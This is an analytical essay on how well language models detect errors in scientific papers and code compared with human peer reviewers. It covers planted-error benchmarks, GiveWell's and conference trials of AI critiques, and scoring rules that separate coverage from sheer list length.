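*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) provides the usual human baseline. It analysed a trial in which 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, either received training or joined a control group. Three papers were each planted with nine major and five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, the average reviewer spotted between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors (29% to 33%), depending on the paper.

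The number of errors found varied a lot between reviewers. For the paper with the lowest average, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same 29% chance of spotting each error, so some reviewers must have been considerably better at spotting errors than others. Training probably doesn't eliminate this difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

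News reports on a newer experiment put the human detection rate at about 27%, presumably averaged over all 14 errors. If so, the *BMJ* reviewers found roughly 16% to 24% of the minor errors, a lower rate than for the major ones. This adds a little evidence that important problems are not generally harder to find.

The 27% is also the average for a single reviewer, and journals usually use several. Three independent reviewers with that average would together find at most 61% of the errors (1 − 0.73³), and fewer if some errors are hard for everyone.

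### Planted errors in 2026

In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the *BMJ* test to 15 language models. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a report for the Russian science site N + 1, describes two sets of papers. One came from the 2008 experiment. The other contained randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Two Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, compared each review with a fixed answer key without knowing who had written the review.

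The weakest model found 53% of the errors. *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, from the Polish news site Geekweek Interia, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found the most, 96% overall and up to 99% in the newer papers. Gomenyuk's report gives the 99% as the rate for serious errors. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%. The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per paper. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the top result, because Opus 5.5 did at least as well on the 2026 papers as on those whose errors have been in the literature since 2008.

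A high score on this test requires a long list of criticisms. A reviewer who finds 96% of 14 errors must make about 13 separate criticisms, unless one of them covers several errors. With the limit of five criticisms that Kim and colleagues set for their models, even a perfect reviewer would usually score no more than 36%. The human rate of 27% is about 3.8 errors per paper, which may partly reflect how many problems a referee bothers to write down. A referee who sees that the randomisation was faulty might reasonably recommend rejection without listing the minor errors.

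Гоменюк gives no figures for critiques per review or for false alarms, and both affect what the scores mean. If every model listed 18 critiques and the judges made false matches as often as Kim and colleagues' judge, a model would have a 44% chance of getting credit for an error it missed. Removing that credit would lower a score of 96% only to 93%, but it would lower a score of 53% to 16%. The top models would still outscore the human reviewers, but the weakest model no longer would. A fixed answer key probably makes false matches rarer than this.

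The judges and the winning model come from the same company. This is less worrying here than when a judge model rates whole reviews, because the answer key leaves less room for the judge's preferences.

Li, who elsewhere objects to AI review, agrees that spotting errors is a strength of AI, but writes that this test has little in common with typical review in the life sciences. Gomenyuk suggests treating the models more as a spellchecker than as a replacement for reviewers. The comparison slightly understates what the models can do, since they can detect biased allocation to treatment groups, but both tasks consist of finding departures from known rules.

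**Economics papers.** Models have improved just as quickly outside medicine. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, built a benchmark of errors in policy evaluation, the branch of economics that estimates the effects of taxes, subsidies and laws. They wanted to check 1,000 AI-written papers from their own project, which was too expensive to do by hand. They drew up a codebook of error types, then measured how often 80 combinations of models and settings detected a known error.

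The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July a model called Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. Scores from 2024 or 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what current models miss, though they can still show how list length and error detection are related.

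The 99% figure is for papers with one known error each. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall drops when a paper contains several, as papers under real review usually do. A reviewer that finds one problem may stop searching or give the others too little attention. In the job-training paper, a model might reliably catch the dropouts if they were the only flaw, but miss them when the difference in schooling is also present.

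Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott estimated precision with an older model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. Their precision estimate and the 99% recall therefore come from different models. They also found that the models' stated confidence was too unreliable for deciding when a person could skip checking the result.

### Papers that their authors withdrew

Planted errors are artificial, so *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) used real ones. The study started with 6,018 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv, a public repository, because of critical errors. Many withdrawal notes didn't specify the error, so Zhang and Abernethy kept only the 1,225 papers whose notes described a specific error that a reader could find in the manuscript. This excluded errors such as bugs in the code. They tested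 five models on 245 of the remaining papers, about half of them in mathematics.

Each model was asked to list the most critical problems in each paper, up to five. A paper counted as a hit if two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, both agreed that at least one listed problem was exactly the error in the author's note. The judges also read the paper and decided whether each listed problem was real, which gives an estimate of validity precision. The last column of the table divides the hit rate by the length of the list.

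| Model (2025) | Problems listed per paper | Hit rate | Precision (judged real) | Hits per 100 problems listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.8 | 48.2% | 29.5% | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3 | 39.2% | 35.2% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 | 38.4% | 23.3% | 10 |
| o4-mini | 4.7 | 38.0% | 26.7% | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.6 | 11.0% | 36.4% | 7 |

The model with the longest lists had the highest hit rate, but longer lists did not always find more errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed 1.4 fewer problems per paper than o4-mini and still found slightly more of the errors. Across the 245 papers, o3 listed about 370 more problems than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the judges accepted 57 more as real (350 against 293). At that rate, an author who switched from Gemini to o3 would have had about six extra problems to check for every extra real one.

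Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported no problems in 64.9% of the papers. When Zhang and Abernethy supplied the papers' LaTeX source code instead of PDFs, its lists grew from 1.6 problems to 3.4 and its hit rate rose from 11.0% to 24.1%. Both roughly doubled, so the number of hits per 100 problems barely changed. The change of format may also have helped Claude understand the papers, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of list length than a test where only the length changes.

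These figures depend heavily on the second judge. Gemini alone credited o3 with finding the right error in 80.4% of papers, whereas o3 as judge did so in 50.2%. In one case, a model had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, while the author's note mentioned equation 13. Gemini called it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation. If the joint verdict is right, Gemini credited o3 in about 62% of the papers where o3 had missed the error. With lists averaging 4.8 problems, a false-match rate of about 18% per problem would be enough to produce that. A lenient judge can therefore inflate the score even when the reference list contains a single, clearly described error.

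Zhang and Abernethy had no human reviewers for comparison. A low human score on these papers would not be surprising, though, since each paper's authors had missed its errors when they posted it.

### One critic at four lengths

All these comparisons are between different models or inputs. With OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model that reviewed computer code, researchers could directly adjust the length of the critique list that the same system produced.

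In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then compared four reviews of the same code without knowing the source of each. They rated whether each review caught the bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings.

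CriticGPT's reviews consisted of "highlights", each a quoted piece of code with a comment, which is roughly one critique. To write a review, the system forced the model to begin a highlight, sampled four continuations and kept the two with the highest reward scores. It then forced each of these to add another highlight, again with four continuations, and did this three times. This produced 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidate reviews. The system chose the one with the highest value of:

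- Reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

The length modifier is the amount added to a review's reward score for each highlight. Suppose one candidate has 3 highlights and a reward score of 1.2, and another has 5 highlights and a score of 0.8, perhaps because the last two are petty. The second has two more highlights but scores 0.4 lower, so the system chooses it only if the modifier is above 0.2. Raising the modifier gives a longer review without retraining the model, and the reward score is still higher for the better of two reviews of equal length.

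McAleese and colleagues used four settings, which gave averages of 2, 3, 4 and 5 highlights per review. Reviews with more highlights were more comprehensive, but they also contained more nitpicks and invented problems. They used the setting with four highlights as their standard version, and wrote that they did not know which balance between comprehensiveness and false or trivial criticism would be most useful to the people checking the code.

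They ran the same search with ordinary ChatGPT, whose reviews averaged 4 to 7 highlights. Its reviews also became more comprehensive but were never as precise as CriticGPT's. Training the critic therefore improved the trade-off between comprehensiveness and precision, while the modifier only selected a point on it. This fits the results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in Kim and colleagues' benchmark, where the value of a longer list depended on which system wrote it.

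In one published example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a permitted folder, and it checked whether the file's path began with that folder's name. CriticGPT correctly flagged that another folder whose name began the same way would pass the check. It added a criticism that the program opened files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else.

Human contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either model did. McAleese and colleagues think the biggest reason was that the contractors wrote shorter reviews, though gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs also contributed. Much of the models' lead in coverage therefore seems to have come from the volume of their critiques.

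Letting people edit the model's list worked better than changing its length. When contractors started from CriticGPT's review, they often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The edited reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but had fewer nitpicks and invented problems. None of the four settings achieved this combination. The automatic filter that Kim and colleagues tried was less selective and removed many good critiques along with the bad ones.

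### What known errors leave out

Planted errors can be hard to find. McAleese and colleagues compared theirs with bugs in ChatGPT's own output that a contractor had already caught. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. This is to be expected, since the people planting them were trying to fool a critic.

The planted bugs differed from natural ones in ways that favoured the models. Contractors preferred model reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's reviews only 63% of the time on code with natural bugs. Before the search step was added, CriticGPT had also learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A model can therefore score well on a planted-error test even if its criticism covers a narrower range of problems, especially if developers have trained it on similar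 errors.

A test understates precision when its answer key omits real flaws. In Zhang and Abernethy's test, o3 found the author's stated error in 118 papers, but the judges accepted 350 of the roughly 1,180 problems it listed as real. If each hit came from one critique, about 230 of the accepted problems were not in any author's note. Counting only matches as correct would have given o3 a precision of 10% instead of about 30%. The same thing happens with planted errors, because the original text usually has flaws of its own. Some of McAleese and colleagues' contractors rated a model's review as more comprehensive than the answer key they had just written.

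A test in which every text has a serious error also can't show how a reviewer behaves when there is little to find. McAleese and colleagues came closer to testing this by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters marked such answers down that much only 6% of the time. CriticGPT thus found many errors that people had missed, but about three in four of its reports did not reveal a serious problem.

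Judgement is the most important thing these tests leave out. Planting a wrong sample size or removing a control group is much easier than planting a lack of novelty or a question that nobody in the field needs answered. In Kim and colleagues' study, Claude correctly reported that an ecologist's models explained at most 36% of the variance, but wrongly treated this as a serious weakness. A planted-error test would not penalise that mistake unless it also scored false alarms. It would also give a reviewer the same credit for finding a fatal error whether the error was listed first or seventeenth out of eighteen.

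## What authors and researchers found when they used the critiques

Tests with answer keys also don't measure how long it takes to read a list of critiques, and few organisations that use AI critiques have recorded this. GiveWell did in its 2025 trial, and also counted how many critiques its staff considered worth pursuing.

### What a useful critique cost GiveWell

For each grantmaking area, ChatGPT first wrote a 15-to-20-page overview of the academic literature. Staff gave this overview to a second model, along with GiveWell's report and some internal documents. They prompted the model to choose its 15 critiques by checking whether the report already dealt with each candidate and estimating how much each would change the programme's cost-effectiveness.

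About 85% of the AI's critiques were mistaken or unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions. Some objected to data that GiveWell doesn't use. GiveWell writes in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the AI "was not helpful for filtering its own results", so researchers had to do the filtering.

Each area took about 75 minutes of staff time, which gives a cost per useful critique:

- Minutes per useful critique = staff minutes per list ÷ (critiques on the list × share that are useful)

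If 15% of 15 critiques are useful, each useful critique takes about 33 minutes of staff time (75 minutes ÷ 2.25 useful critiques). By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that newer models had raised the useful share to around 30%, mostly because their critiques contained fewer fabrications and showed a better grasp of the research. If that's right and total staff time is unchanged, the time per useful critique falls to about 17 minutes. But GiveWell calls the 30% a rough guess and did not repeat the trial to check it.

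The 75 minutes also includes about 15 minutes of preparation, according to GiveWell's main write-up, which leaves an hour for reading, or four minutes per critique. A shorter list therefore saves time per useful critique only if the model is reasonably good at choosing what to keep. If the model had kept five critiques without being able to tell which were useful, staff would have spent 35 minutes to get 0.75 useful critiques on average, or 47 minutes for each. With a perfect filter, each useful critique would have taken about 11 minutes.

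GiveWell's results for each area show how many of the useful critiques were new to its staff.

| Area | Critiques listed | Worth investigating | New to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |
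| Seasonal malaria drugs for children | three separate lists | 3 | 0 |

The longest single list, on malnutrition, had only two useful critiques. In the five areas with one list each, staff found 14 useful critiques, 6 of them new. At 75 minutes per area, that is 27 minutes per useful critique and just over an hour per new one.

Spending an hour to get a new idea could be a good use of time for GiveWell, which directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year. However, a critique counted as "useful" if staff only thought it worth investigating, and GiveWell did not expect the exercise to lead to major changes in its grants. It also hasn't compared the results with what a researcher would find by reading the literature for the same 75 minutes.

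The AI helped most where GiveWell had not yet read much of the literature. On syphilis, it warned that few of the women's partners receive treatment and pointed to studies that staff had not seen. Staff already knew of the general problem, so the table doesn't count this critique as new, but the studies were still valuable. One study GiveWell cites on this point found that only 18.3% of partners in Kampala had received treatment, and GiveWell acknowledges that it may be underestimating reinfection. GiveWell has studied bed nets for years, and the AI rarely raised anything about them that staff had not considered. The exception was that better housing might explain some of the fall in malaria that GiveWell attributes to the nets.

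Useful critiques sometimes came with invented evidence. One of the model's critiques was that free chlorine dispensers might discourage local officials from investing in piped water. It cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that apparently never took place, but GiveWell still plans to look into the concern. Staff had to judge ideas separately from their evidence, because rejecting every critique with a false citation would have meant missing this one.

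The trial used models that are now more than a year old. A GiveWell employee predicted in the forum discussion that by the end of 2026, a first pass by AI would be worthwhile in almost all cases.

### The survey at AAAI-26

Unlike GiveWell's staff, who asked for criticism, authors at AAAI-26 received an AI review whether or not they wanted one. Biswas and colleagues attached a questionnaire to each AI and human review and received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews.

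Biswas and colleagues don't report a response rate, but they acknowledge that the respondents selected themselves. Authors returned 575 questionnaires about the 22,977 AI reviews, so they rated at most 2.5% of them. The differences between AI and human reviews were statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out bias from self-selection. If authors who were impressed or annoyed by the AI review were more likely to answer, a larger sample would have the same bias.

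Respondents rated the AI reviews better on six of nine criteria. On a five-point scale, the largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). The AI reviews were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Of the respondents, 53.9% considered the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

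The free-text comments were similarly split. A language model sorted the 320 usable comments into themes. The most common complaint was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Other main complaints included nitpicking and excessive length, while the main points of praise included breadth and thoroughness. One author liked the review but said it leaned towards "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization".

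Biswas and colleagues consider the length easy to fix with tighter limits on output, and describe prioritising issues as ongoing research. GiveWell's experience suggests that fixing the length depends on prioritising, because a system that can't prioritise may cut the wrong critiques.

The AAAI system's results give some support to this worry. It reviewed each paper in stages, one of which dealt only with significance, and then compiled the findings into a final review. Biswas and colleagues tested it on papers with planted errors. The significance stage caught 53% of the 154 significance errors, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%. They mentioned 76% of the correctness errors. Compiling the reviews therefore seems to have lost some of the big-picture problems that respondents complained the AI overlooked.

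Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. But a critique can help an author improve a paper even if it doesn't change anyone's view of whether to accept it.

### One AI review against three human ones

Authors in the life sciences were less favourable. Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (*How do authors want to use AI for review?*, 2026) contacted 408 authors whose manuscripts had been through Review Commons, a service that reviews papers independently of any journal. Of these, 126 (31%) took part, and 109 rated an AI review from the company QED Science alongside the human reviews they had already received.

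The authors scored the human and AI reviews on seven qualities from 0 to 5. They rated the human reviews higher on five, including "critical" (identifying the most relevant gaps accurately) and "detailed" (covering all aspects of the paper well), and rated the two about equally on clarity and politeness. This looks like the opposite of the AAAI result, where respondents considered the AI reviews more thorough.

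The two surveys made different comparisons, though. AAAI respondents rated each review separately, while Lemberger and colleagues compared one AI review with all of a paper's human reviews combined, typically three. Three reviewers normally cover more than one does, so an AI review could be more thorough than the average human review but less thorough than the three together. The surveys also involved different fields and systems, and Lemberger and colleagues used an early version of QED's software.

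The authors knew which reviews came from AI, so their general opinion of AI may have affected the scores. Mastboim and Rechavi founded QED Science, and Lemberger runs Review Commons, so the team had an interest in both sides of the comparison. Authors most often said they would like to use such tools to check their own work before submission.

Leblanc and Picek (2026), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, asked more directly about missed points. They added an AI review to the human ones at two small computer science venues and received 56 responses from 159 authors. Of the respondents, 80% said the AI review raised issues the human reviewers had not, and 82% said the reverse. The same share used at least some of the AI's suggestions in the final version of their paper.

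These are percentages of authors, not of critiques. An author would answer yes to both questions if the AI had spotted an unlabelled axis and a human had spotted a fatal flaw. Many respondents said that the AI misjudged how serious problems were. One paper received two accepts and one weak accept from its human reviewers, but the AI review averaged a weak reject and, according to the author, hugely amplified limitations already stated in the paper. The prompt at that venue had asked for the standards of a top conference, which may partly explain the harsher review.

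### Feedback that authors can ignore

Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives its critiques only to a paper's authors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool reviewed over 4,700 papers before the STOC and ICML deadlines. At STOC, 92.7% of the 124 survey respondents called the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 55.8% said it was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. At least 37% therefore called it helpful without saying it was mostly or entirely grounded in fact.

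There is good evidence that experts can get value from a noisy list. In a post about the STOC trial, *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) write that authors "carefully filtered out the noise" and kept the parts that were right. One respondent said that the tool had found an "embarrassingly simple bug" that the authors had missed for months. Most authors would be willing to read a page of false alarms to find a mistake like that.

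All these accounts come from the tool's developers, and their figures don't always match. Jayaram and colleagues report that 90.7% of 733 ICML respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful. The conference's own blog post, *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, reports 73.3% of 869. Both figures are high, but the gap between them is a reason not to read much into small differences between surveys.

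Filtering also takes longer as the list grows. Jayaram and colleagues explain why they did not just run a model many times and combine the results. If each run lists 10 issues and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error, ten runs produce about 100 issues to check and, on average, one critical error. Checking them at GiveWell's rate of four minutes per critique would take nearly seven hours, and there is a 35% chance that none of the ten runs would find a critical error. Their tool instead assigns parts of the paper to separate agents and removes duplicates before the author sees the review.

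### When authors must answer every point

Li objects to long AI reviews mainly when journals require authors to reply to every comment, and is less worried about AI reviews used as optional second opinions. An author who can ignore a trivial critique loses a few minutes, but one who must answer it has to explain politely why it is trivial, and may run an unnecessary analysis to satisfy the editor.

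In the job-training example, suppose that reading a critique takes four minutes and writing a reply takes 30. If the authors had to reply to every critique, the model's 18 would take them just over 10 hours and the human's 6 about 3.4 hours. If replies were optional, they could read the model's whole list in 72 minutes and spend another half an hour on its one priority point. The 30 minutes is only a guess, but at any realistic figure, writing compulsory replies would take longer than reading the critiques.

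The obvious answer to Li is to keep AI feedback optional, and the Google trials suggest that this works well for expert authors. It may work less well for beginners, who are worse at recognising a bad critique. If replies are optional, the job-training researchers might also skim past a critique about the trainees' schooling because it would be hard to fix. Compulsory replies are partly meant to prevent that.

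At AAAI-26, replying to the AI review was optional, but an author who ignored a critique risked a human reviewer taking it seriously. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) says that authors "may submit a rebuttal to the AI review", and that the human reviewers could read it. Authors whose papers advanced to the second phase received the survey at the start of the reply period, so some may have rated the AI review before answering it. Li points out that no study has yet tested AI reviews in a standard cycle with compulsory replies.

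### What authors want and what they can't see

Authors tend to give lower ratings to reviews that recommend rejection. The AI reviews at AAAI-26 made no recommendations, which may have helped their ratings and could be one reason their advantage was larger among authors than among committee members. It is probably not the only reason, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

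Authors do not always prefer the review that gives them less work. In the ICML survey, 31% of respondents with experimental results said that the feedback had led them to run new experiments, and 35% of those with theoretical results said that it had revealed gaps that took over an hour to fix. They did this work in private, before anyone had judged the paper, when fixing a problem could only help them. They might have been much less happy to get the same request from a referee after submission.

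Authors also can't report a problem that no review mentions. GiveWell came closest to being able to count such omissions. While testing AI critiques of its seasonal malaria programme, it had a separate staff team that spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in the same programme. The AI raised some of the same concerns about monitoring without seeing the team's work, but GiveWell doesn't say how many of the team's other findings the AI missed.

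## Ways to score coverage separately from volume

Every test of coverage needs a list of problems that did not come from the reviewer under test, and GiveWell's separate staff team had one. Experts who only check a model's own list rarely supply what is missing. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), experts pruned an AI agent's deliberately over-long list of the practical effects of scientists' research and added nothing of their own. Their verdicts covered only what the agent had proposed, so the study compared the agent's searches with people's to measure what it had missed.

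Even with an independent list, plain recall favours whoever writes most. Several scoring rules correct for this, some taken from older fields that had the same problem.

### Recall at a fixed budget

The simplest rule ignores everything after the first K critiques.

- Recall at K = reference points matched by the first K critiques ÷ all reference points

In the job-training example, the model's 18 critiques matched five of the eight reference points, and the human's six matched four. If the model's first six critiques match one priority point and one other, its recall at six is 2/8, or 0.25, compared with 0.50 for the human.

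The model has to rank the critiques itself, because an evaluator who picked out the best six would be doing part of the reviewer's job. We can test its ranking against a random order. If no two critiques match the same point, K critiques drawn at random from a list of n have an expected recall of K/n times that of the full list. For the model this is 6/18 × 0.63, or 0.21, so its ranking is barely better than chance.

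Medical researchers make a similar comparison with lists of possible diagnoses. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1-preview 143 difficult published cases. The correct diagnosis was somewhere on the model's list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%. A reader who acted only on the first suggestion would miss about a third of the correct diagnoses the model listed.

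A budget also limits the highest possible score. With six critiques and eight reference points, a reviewer can score at most 0.75 unless one critique covers two points. When K is smaller than the number of reference points, dividing by K instead removes this limit. The same problem can arise without a formal budget. Sun and colleagues compared human critiques averaging 3.31 units of information with GPT-4 reference critiques averaging 7.02. If each human unit covered one reference unit, the average human critique could cover only 47% of the average reference. Critiques by other models averaged 8.10 units, enough to cover all of it.

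Reviewers can get around a budget by packing three criticisms into one bullet, so the evaluator should split the review into separate critiques before applying the budget. The evaluator should also set the budget K before seeing any results. Scoring the first five critiques of a long list is a different test from telling the model to write at most five, as Kim and colleagues did, because that instruction may also change which problems the model mentions.

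### A curve of recall against length

Any single K is somewhat arbitrary, so an evaluator can calculate recall at 1, 2, 3 and so on and plot the results. In the example, the human's curve ends at 0.50 after six critiques. The model's curve is at 0.25 after six and passes 0.50 only with its fifth match, which is the ninth critique at the earliest. If the fifth match is the fifteenth critique, an author who reads fewer than fifteen gets no more coverage from the model's list than from the human's.

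The slope shows how much more reading it takes to find each new point. The model's last twelve critiques match three new points, or one for every four critiques. At GiveWell's rate of four minutes per critique, each new point takes 16 minutes to find. That may be worthwhile for a paper that will influence a large grant, but too long for a first draft.

Human referees often don't rank their critiques, so their curves may reflect the order of the paper's sections. Averaging over random orders is fairer to them, but the model's curve should then be averaged the same way in at least one comparison. When an evaluator averages curves over many papers, lists of different lengths cause another problem. If a list of six critiques drops out of the average at the seventh, the rest of the curve covers only papers that received longer reviews, and these may be the papers with more to criticise. The evaluator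 can avoid this by keeping each finished list in the average at its final recall.

### Weights for priority points

Neither a budget nor a curve distinguishes an unlabelled axis from a broken comparison group. Weights do.

- Weighted recall = total weight of the matched reference points ÷ total weight of all reference points

If each priority point has a weight of 3 and each other point a weight of 1, the eight points in the example have a total weight of 14. The human matched all three priority points and one other, and scored 10/14 (0.71). The model matched one priority point and four others, and scored 7/14 (0.50).

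The ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of 3 as the weight. With a weight of w, the human scores 3w + 1 and the model scores w + 4, so the human leads whenever w is above 1.5. Reporting this break-even weight lets readers apply their own view of how much worse a serious omission is.

The weighted total can still hide a serious omission. A reviewer with two priority points and one minor point would score 7/14, the same as the model, although that review is probably more useful. It is therefore better to also report recall of the priority points separately, which is 3/3 for the human and 1/3 for the model. The weights also don't penalize length, so a reviewer who matched all eight points with 94 critiques would score 1. Combining the weights with a budget of six reduces the model's score to 4/14 (0.29).

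### Vital nuggets and a length allowance

TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems, combined priorities and length in a single score more than twenty years ago. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees (2003) describes a pilot in which eight systems answered 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?", with no limit on length. Recall alone would not work as a score, because a system could achieve perfect recall by returning the entire document collection.

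The assessors listed facts, called nuggets, about each subject and marked as vital those that a good answer must contain. Later work calls the rest "okay". The assessors also tried to count every fact in an answer, which ordinary precision requires, but found this unworkable, so the score uses the answer's length instead.

- Allowance = 100 characters for each nugget matched, vital or not
- Precision = 1 if the answer is within its allowance, and otherwise allowance ÷ length
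- Recall = vital nuggets matched ÷ all vital nuggets
- F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

β sets how much more recall matters than precision. According to Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, it was 5 in the pilot and 3 in the following year's main test. One answer to the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?" matched two of the three vital nuggets and one non-vital nugget, so it had a recall of 2/3 and an allowance of 300 characters.

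An okay nugget can't raise recall, but it adds to the length allowance. This is a sensible way to treat a correct remark about a missing citation, which neither makes a review good nor spoils it. To apply the rule to critiques, we could allow two critiques for each reference point matched. The human's six critiques are within the allowance of eight, so the human scores 1.00. The model has 18 critiques and an allowance of ten, so its precision is 0.56. Its vital recall is 1/3, which gives a score of 0.35 with β = 3.

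The choice of β matters a lot. An answer that contains every vital nugget but is ten times longer than its allowance scores 0.74 with β = 5 and 0.18 with β = 1. When Voorhees gave precision more weight in the pilot, a system whose answers averaged 165 characters rose from fourth place to first, and one whose answers averaged 1,237 characters fell from sixth to last.

Language models can now do most of this work. In *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), they identify the nuggets in each answer, which human assessors used to do. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) uses "strict vital recall", which counts only vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. Under a rule like this, a comment that the comparison group "could be described in more detail" would get no credit for finding the problem with the trainees' schooling. But strict vital recall doesn't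 penalize length, so it needs a separate limit on how much a system can write.

### Thoroughness times validity, and F1@K

Usability researchers multiply two shares.

- Effectiveness = thoroughness × validity

Thoroughness is the share of real problems that the evaluator found, and validity is the share of reported problems that are real. Their product is low if either one is low, but it is a weak defence against padding when the list is already poor. If only matched critiques count as real, adding a critique to the model's list raises its expected score whenever the critique has more than a 13% chance of matching a new point, compared with 19% under F1. For the human's list, the thresholds are almost the same, at 30% for the product and 29% for F1.

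F1@K, introduced in 2024 for long factual answers, uses no reference list. It assumes that a reader wants about K correct facts.

- Recall at K for facts = correct facts ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = harmonic mean of this recall and the share of facts that are correct

After K correct facts, further correct ones can't raise recall but still raise precision slightly, while each wrong one lowers precision. With K set at six and experts judging which critiques are valid, the model scores 0.91 and the human 0.83. F1@K can therefore show whether a list contains enough sound critiques, but not whether they are the ones the author needed. Measuring that would require combining F1@K with a list of priority points.

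### Duplicates and valid new critiques

In the TREC tests, some questions asked for a list, such as the names of chewing gums. An assessor marked which correct answers were distinct, and only those counted. Precision was the number of distinct correct answers divided by the total number of answers the system returned, so each repeated answer lowered the score.

An evaluator of reviews can copy this rule or merge duplicates before counting. Suppose the model makes its point about the dropouts three times, which lengthens its list from 18 critiques to 20. If every matching critique counts as good, precision rises from 5/18 (0.28) to 7/20 (0.35). Under the TREC rule it falls to 5/20 (0.25), and after merging it stays at 0.28. The TREC rule is better if the author will receive the list as it is, because they will have to read the repetitions, while merging is better if the software will remove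 them first.

Merging can also lose distinct critiques, as when an evaluator merges all critiques of the same figure and a complaint about missing error bars is counted as one about colours. People should therefore check a sample of the merged pairs, and the study should report the number of critiques before and after merging.

Valid critiques that match no reference point can earn credit if experts, preferably without knowing who wrote them, add them to the reference list, as Phan and colleagues' judge model did:

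- Expanded recall = (matched points + the reviewer's valid new points) ÷ (original points + everyone's valid new points)

In the example, ten of the model's unmatched critiques and one of the human's were valid. If all eleven are different, the list grows to 19 points, and the model's recall becomes 15/19 (0.79) and the human's 5/19 (0.26). Weights only partly offset this. If the new points are all minor, the human leads only if a priority point has a weight of more than 6, up from 1.5. It therefore seems better to count valid new points separately and add one to the original list only if experts consider it a priority.

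A judge model may work for the first round of checking. In Phan and colleagues' study, experts identified 53 critical flaws that only one reviewer had raised. The judge model accepted 50 of them (94%), about the same share as for critical flaws that several reviewers had raised. Since the judge model also tends to accept generic flaws, the experts' time is probably best spent checking the critiques it accepts.

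The table shows the example's scores under all these rules.

| Rule | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recall | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Recall at six | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Weighted recall | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Weighted recall at six | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Nugget score (β = 3) | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Thoroughness × validity, only matches count as valid | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Thoroughness × validity, experts judge validity | 0.42 | 0.52 |
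| F1@6, experts judge validity | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Expanded recall | 0.26 | 0.79 |

The model wins only under plain recall and the rules that credit valid unmatched critiques regardless of their importance. A formula can't determine whether ten sound minor points make up for two missed priority points, because that depends on what the author needs the review for.

### Rubrics that only add points

A rubric lists what a good answer could contain and how many points each item is worth. If no item subtracts points, the total is a form of weighted recall, and adding to an answer cannot lower its score.

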